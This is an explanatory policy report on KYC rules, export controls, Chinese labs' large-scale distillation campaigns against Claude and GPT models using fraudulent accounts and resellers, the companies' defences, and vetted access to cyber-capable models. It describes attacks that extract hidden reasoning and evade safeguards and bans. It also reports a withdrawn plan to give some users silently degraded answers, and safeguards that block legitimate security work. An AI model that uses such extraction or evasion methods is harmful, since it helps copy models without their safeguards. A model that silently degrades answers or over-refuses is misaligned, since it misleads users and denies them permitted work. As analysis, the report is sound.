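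The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against broad know-your-customer rules in November 2026. It said such rules are justified only if officials can identify the risky transactions, milder measures won't work, and the information leads to useful enforcement, and it doubted all three. Its main example is a rule for customers who do cybersecurity work. A security tester hired by a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang might send a model exactly the same request, and asking them what they are doing won't distinguish them because the criminal will lie.

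Cato also compared the proposal with US banking law, under which banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. In one year, the wider reporting system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, which led to 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. People avoid the threshold by splitting their deposits. AI users could likewise divide their work among accounts or companies, or run an open-weight model themselves.

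Cato also objected that records of security work would show attackers which companies were looking for weaknesses and where. It argued that researchers and journalists might stop asking legitimate questions if they expected the government to see them, and that small AI companies would find compliance harder to afford than large ones. It suggested that governments first try tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity.

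The banking figures understate the benefits of the rules because they leave out investigations by other agencies and crimes that the rules deterred. Tougher penalties also have limited use against resellers in China, and Cato conceded that American subpoenas have little force abroad. Cato's argument about evasion is stronger, because resellers already spread their customers across many accounts, much as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

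Much of the disagreement over identity checks depends on what they are meant to achieve. They are unlikely to keep out someone who needs one account for a few days and will use another person's identity. They may do more against an operation that needs thousands of accounts, because it must pay for each identity and replace any the seller detects. Cato accepts KYC where a developer gives a few partners early access to its most powerful systems, so the dispute is about how far to extend KYC beyond such partners.

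### US rules on remote access

American export controls were written mainly for goods and technical information that cross a border. A customer who rents a chip or a model over the internet uses it without receiving it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies used foreign cloud services to get around the controls on advanced chips.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. Two years later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' access over the internet to export-controlled goods. Both proposals focus on rented computing power. They might also cover someone who buys tokens from a model running on the seller's chips, depending on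 how officials define access.

The June order to Anthropic relied on existing law and applied directly to models. One possible basis is the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as such an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the order didn't explain which military or intelligence uses the models enabled, and that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed an exemption for software already in wide circulation.

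The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. This let the department approve whole organisations instead of requiring a separate licence for each foreign employee, but the exemption did not cover unlisted buyers, even if they could pay.

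## Chinese laboratories and the fraudulent accounts

Account bans and identity checks should work best against a buyer who needs thousands of accounts. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused several large Chinese AI developers of sending millions of requests to American models through networks of fraudulent accounts and using the answers to train their own models.

### How distillation works

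In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers and discards the poor ones. It then adjusts the student's weights to make similar answers more likely. The prompts determine which skills the student learns, so a developer that wants a model that programs better sends programming tasks. The teacher can also score the student's own answers, and the developer can train the student to get higher scores.

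AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission, which Anthropic and OpenAI forbid when the aim is to build a competing model. Those who distil a model particularly want its reasoning, because it can contain steps that the final answer leaves out. Both companies hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

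### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average account made only about 670 exchanges.

The companies bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. A single prompt, such as a request for Claude to act as a data analyst, could look harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It linked them to the companies through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of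 senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table compares its counts with those from February. All the counts are minimums, and the daily averages assume that "May to July" means three full months.

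| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
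| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | | |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At the middle price estimated below, an account at that pace would use about $1,500 of tokens a month, so a cap of $5,000 a month, the highest in Anthropic's standard tiers in October 2025, would not have stopped the campaign. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

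Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). This count overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic identified it, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

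Moonshot spread its requests much more thinly. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A per-account limit low enough to stop that would also stop most ordinary customers.

Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded them to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi models, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with some of its customers. As a result, Claude answered people whom Anthropic would have refused to serve. One user, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked what they thought was Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour.

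Some developers could get training data without opening any accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with the models.

### The US advisory and OpenAI's reports

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It adds that the Chinese government probably knew about this.

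The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large number of requests doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 had already come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

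OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, about four each. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

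OpenAI identified a core group of these users as people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. On 20 November it reported that it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that OpenAI had told the US Congress in February about signs that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models.

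### The evidence and the replies

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. SCSP, an American think tank that supports stronger protection against distillation, treats Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified (*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, 2026). Johnson noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the July campaign to Moonshot (*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026). Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports controls on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason for them.

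The accusations are more credible because Anthropic and OpenAI each traced activity on their own systems to Moonshot, and Anthropic says that other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms. The exact counts are less certain because resellers mix their customers' requests, and Anthropic found DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's traffic in accounts that it had linked to Alibaba. Its totals may also include exchanges with other purposes, such as answering Moonshot's customers or helping Alibaba's engineers with their research.

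Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that he could not yet judge whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. In October, Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations, and in November, Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its use of American models.

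In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese officials at a meeting in Chengdu. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose covert distillation amounted to such theft. Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins.

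### What 151 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic's report doesn't give the length or price of Alibaba's exchanges, so any estimate has to assume both. Alibaba targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The table uses the rates for the models before and after them, Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, which both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

| Assumed exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price of one | Price of 151 million |
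|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 500 | 500 | $0.015 | $2.3 million |
| Problem with written-out reasoning | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0.06 | $9.1 million |
| Step in an agent task | 20,000 | 5,000 | $0.225 | $34 million |

Alibaba wanted reasoning and long agent tasks, so a list price of $9 million to $34 million is plausible. Caching would reduce the cost of the agent tasks. Alibaba probably paid much less, since resellers in China usually charged about a seventh of list price. At that rate, the bill would be $1.3 million to $5 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

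Training a frontier model in 2026 probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At list price, Alibaba's tokens would cost 3% to 11% as much as a $300 million training run.

This comparison overstates the advantage of distillation, because a developer needs a capable student model before it can distil anything. Alibaba still had to train its Qwen models on huge amounts of text and then train them again on Claude's answers, using its own chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on how much computing power is available for training.

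Distillation mainly saves a lab the cost of producing good training examples in other ways. If experts charged a hypothetical $50 for each worked solution, a million solutions would cost $50 million, more than the highest estimate of the cost of all of Alibaba's exchanges.

DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, according to the US advisory, because it leaves out the price of the teacher's answers. The advisory doesn't estimate that price, which could be small. At six cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost $9,000. The campaign that the agencies describe was longer and covered more models, so it would have cost more.

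### From rented to owned capability

An ordinary customer pays for every answer and loses access when the seller closes the account. A distiller loses access too, but it can still use the answers it has already collected to train several models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's outputs for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

American companies have spent heavily on protecting their models' weights from theft, but distillation gets around those protections, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. A buyer who never obtains the weights can still train a new model that reproduces some of what the original does.

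Whether this saves money depends on how much the buyer will use the student. Suppose that collecting the answers and training on them costs D dollars, renting the teacher costs c per request, and running the student costs k per request. If the student is good enough to replace the teacher, distillation becomes cheaper after

n = D / (c − k)

requests. With D at $20 million, c at six cents and k at one cent, n is 400 million. A company that handles 3 million requests a day would get there in about four and a half months, while one that handles 10,000 a day would need more than a century. Distillation on this scale therefore suits companies that sell AI services to the public, although a small project can distil a narrow skill for far less.

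The Reuters investigation cites one such project. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a cheaper model and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Even at a dollar an answer, the original 5,000 would have cost only $5,000. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

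### How much the student learns

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, posted on 20 November, describes a test of how much a student model gains from its teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One group of students received the teacher's exact reasoning. The others received the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools, which a customer can normally see.

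After the initial training on these examples, the students that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKDiario reports that after this second stage, the students that had seen the exact reasoning did better only when they could use the largest amount of computation tested for each answer. With less computation, the students trained on ordinary outputs did better.

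OpenAI took this as evidence that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support that for student models with a lot of computing power, but they also suggest that ordinary outputs are useful training material. Any customer can collect those outputs, and a seller can't hide them without making the product useless. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for sellers in general, since the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

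Distillation does not carry over the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject.

For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, which show that distillation has moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, scored and refined the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not call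 for companies to distil American models.

The article in The Straits Times concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run, but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Much of this evidence comes from work the researchers published openly, so it is better evidence of how widely Chinese developers use distillation than of the secret campaigns.

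People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't settle this, because a model's score doesn't show where its skills came from. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American outputs and one without, and only the Chinese developers could run it.

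### What the defences achieved

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the data collected in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, distillers were extracting a tenth to a hundredth as many reasoning tokens as before.

Anthropic tightened the technical protection of Claude's reasoning, added a classifier (a program that detects and blocks extraction attempts), and imposed bans and usage caps on persistent offenders. On 24 September, it also began charging for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money even when they fail. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

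These measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests could be blocked, and customers may have to pay for the blocked ones. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers also had to change their software to work with the new restrictions.

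OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them and adapt to the responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports.

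If each attempt costs the same, a fall in the success rate from 54% to 0.2% makes each successful extraction 270 times as expensive. An attacker who made 16,000 attempts, the number OpenAI saw on two days in July, could expect about 8,600 successes at the old rate and 32 at the new one. Real attackers may do better or worse than OpenAI's test models, and they have more time to look for new methods.

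Both companies ran these measurements themselves. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the reduction would look larger than it was if a distiller found a method Anthropic doesn't detect. Clubic notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold. The 90% to 99% figure is for reasoning tokens, and a distiller can still learn from ordinary answers.

Closing accounts faster also makes distillation more expensive. Anthropic says it often banned accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. At the pace of Alibaba's accounts in the summer, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in that time. If each replacement account needed a $30 identity, the identities would cost about 42 cents per exchange, seven times the middle estimate for the tokens. An account that lasted a month would spread the same $30 over about 26,000 exchanges. An identity check therefore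 costs a distiller little unless the seller also detects misuse quickly.

The US advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. It also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could harm a legitimate customer more than a refusal would, because the customer wouldn't know the answers were worse. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) said more generally that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

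A distiller can also switch sellers. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up because the model's safeguards interfered, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date, according to a US government assessment that Anthropic cited.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's new defences had a similar effect in the autumn. Its unnamed sources said DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's defences were looser, and relied heavily on the model's outputs to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) stresses that no public technical records confirm this. If the report is right, some of the fall Anthropic measured happened because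 the laboratories moved to a competitor. OpenAI strengthened its protections with GPT-6.2 in November and now shares signs of these campaigns with other developers, which makes it harder for a banned buyer to start again elsewhere.

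## Models with a price that most buyers cannot pay

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model at the same price, $8 for input and $40 for output. Anyone with an Anthropic account can buy Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block much of the work people do in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

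Vetted customers pay nothing extra for the looser safeguards, and other customers can't get them by offering more.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and decided that it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Mythos Preview cost $25 for input and $125 for output, five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

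Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in June. At the time, Anthropic said the whole industry had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. But on 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

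Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 and $50. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) shows that by 31 August their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also had the same API rates as each other for input, output, caching and batches. The November price cut applied to both 5.2 models and left Mythos 68% cheaper than in April.

Access widened as the price fell. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. Any security team can now apply for access to Mythos.

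### What an ordinary customer gets

Classifiers check the requests that customers send to Fable. They block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). An older model then answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. At the launch of Fable 5, customers saw a notice when this happened, and Anthropic refused some requests altogether, according to *Behold Mythos!*

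The older model can be much weaker. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer may get less help than that score suggests. On other subjects, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

Few customers encounter these blocks often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that under 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

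Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These figures are consistent if about three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity and the rest biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless. Anthropic ran these tests in its own applications, so API customers doing security work may see a different change.

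With a visible fallback, customers at least know that they are not getting the model they chose. In June Anthropic announced that it would also interfere with some answers about developing AI models, without telling the customer. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently gave worse answers to slow research that conflicted with its developer's goals. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread complaints from researchers.

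### Who can get in

The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The table summarises the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
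| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must have a paid account, pass Anthropic's identity check, and describe their security work. An organisation must also give its registration details and confirm that it follows certain security practices, such as replacing its API keys at least every seven days.

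The Red Team tier requires evidence of experience. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates, and can show a recent contract, test report or client reference. Its staff must pass background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the Specialized tier.

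Someone who can open an ordinary account with a stranger's passport would find this harder to fake. A rich buyer could hire certified testers within weeks, but would have to wait a year for a new firm to qualify by this route, or buy an existing one. Buying a firm may not help much, since only the team named in the application may use the model. Anthropic can also limit or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

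Vetted customers give up some privacy because Anthropic, by default, keeps their Mythos requests and answers for 30 days to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Anthropic is testing a system that would run the same checks on data stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

The customers admitted so far vary widely. Booz Allen, an American government contractor that took part in Glasswing, says one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The company says the job would previously have taken a larger team several months. By December, vetted security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. The programme has also admitted signageOS, whose software manages more than 180,000 devices such as digital signs, according to invidis'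 *Cybersecurity* (2026).

Foreign companies had more trouble at first. Glasswing initially had no Indian members, and Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic arguing that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. Anthropic included unnamed Indian organisations when it expanded the programme in June. In November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2 but did not say which tier it had, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

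Biologists have had to wait longer than security teams. In September, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was open only to invited American organisations, R&D World reported. By November, others could apply.

Anthropic's own tests give some support for caution in biology. The company asked people to work on demanding tasks with Mythos 5.2. On one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next threshold for chemical and biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but asked what result would have crossed that threshold.

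### Selling the results without the model

Customers who can't get into the programme but have a Claude Enterprise contract can still use Claude Security, which runs Mythos 5.2 on their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. When the service launched with Mythos 5, customers paid only for the tokens.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why Anthropic considers it safer to give customers only a repair. These customers have no way to ask for an exploit, whereas a customer who can send the model any prompt may try to steer it towards an attack.

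A company can also hire a vetted security firm that uses Mythos on its behalf. Anthropic must approve each of the firm's services separately, and the firm's staff must review the work before the client sees it. The client can't send prompts to the model or read its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, so nobody can lawfully resell unrestricted access.

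Buyers can pay for a narrow kind of capability through these routes. A hospital can have its software checked without joining the programme, but it can't direct the model through a new kind of investigation. Claude Security is no use to someone who wants to attack another organisation's systems.

### Restricted models at OpenAI and Google

On 30 April, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders. OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI has also set prices for its restricted cyber models, but only approved customers can buy them.

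In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to extend access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

An older model usually answers requests that are blocked on Fable, while OpenAI also sells separate models for approved security work. At both companies, a customer's standing determines how much cyber capability they can buy for the same money.

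Individuals can join both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic after enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, on 28 October and first gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind programme. Franzen reported that the model was still in limited release on 9 November. Most developers, including those who wanted Carbon for ordinary programming, therefore had to wait and use Gemini 4 Argon instead.

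### The argument for selling to defenders first

A model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Anthropic argues for Glasswing on the grounds that defenders should get time to repair their software before attackers have an equally good model. This works only if defenders find important flaws, repair them quickly, and keep their head start long enough.

The evidence is strongest for finding flaws. Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were rated critical or high severity by early October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some members supplied data. The members counted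 the flaws in their own systems, and the figures don't show how many they would have found with other tools.

Anthropic has not published what share of the 129,000 flaws members have fixed, as unwire.hk noted, and unrepaired flaws remain open to attack. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It expects checking and repairing flaws to become the bottleneck. More access to Mythos would not necessarily solve this, because staff who know the systems still have to decide which repairs are safe and which to make first.

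The head start may also be short. Anthropic said in June that models with similar cyber abilities could become more common within six to 12 months. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's cheaper models have caught up quickly. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

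A rival developer that matches the model's ability does not end the head start if it also restricts access to its own model. Attackers benefit when a developer offers the same ability without effective safeguards, or when they bypass the safeguards on an existing model. Open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw, still trail on cybersecurity tests.

### Objections to selective access

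The arrangement lets a private company decide whose software gets checked first. Nasscom's complaint shows how this can leave out companies that maintain important code but have no relationship with the developer. The wider October programme reduces this problem by publishing its criteria and accepting applications.

The US government helps review applicants for the highest tier, which adds some public oversight but also gives one government influence over which foreign organisations can use the model. An Indian power company might reasonably object that a foreign government is helping to decide how well it can test its own grid. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, but that would not settle which government should do so.

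Researchers also object that the safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives. AppSec Santa describes a security researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning and who was approved for the earlier verification programme that afternoon. The researcher thought the process was a reasonable way to get access for people willing to work under their own name.

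Individuals can't apply for the Red Team tier, however good their record, and a researcher who wants to stay anonymous can't apply at all. In November Anthropic warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Organisations waiting for Red Team access can use the Defense tier if they qualify, but it doesn't cover the offensive work they applied to do.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the safeguards by asking what customers would get without them. Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone, so the alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of cases was using Opus in all of them. This is a good argument for ordinary customers, who gained a better model for most of their work. It is less help to an independent security researcher whose requests all fall within the blocked 5%.

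### How vetting changes what money buys

Anthropic measured the value of vetting by running Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten CyScenarioBench challenges, with the safeguards set for different tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
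| None | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense | 46 | 4 | 8% |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 | 68% |

If each attempt cost a hypothetical $20, a success would cost about $29 with Red Team access and $250 with Defense access. The $250 figure is probably too high, because attempts that the safeguards stop early use fewer tokens. For an unvetted customer, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt, so spending more would not have helped unless the customer found a way around them.

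The challenges involve the kind of attack the Defense tier is meant to block, so these results understate its value for defensive work. They do show that permission can come in degrees, since vetting can raise the success rate even for a customer the seller already accepts.

For this work, permission can matter more than the choice of model. With the safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completes about two thirds of the challenges at half the price of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two labs used different tasks, so these scores aren't comparable.

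Vetted customers gain less from Mythos 5.2 on some other tests. It found 89.6% of a set of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But Anthropic says in a footnote to its launch material that the two models find vulnerabilities about equally well on its other tests, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

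Vetted buyers get almost no extra capability outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference came from tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. Anyone can also buy Fable's full programming ability. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether changes are good enough to add to real software projects, Fable cost an average of $6.72 a task at high effort. Opus 5.5 reached nearly the same score at maximum effort for $12.82 a task.

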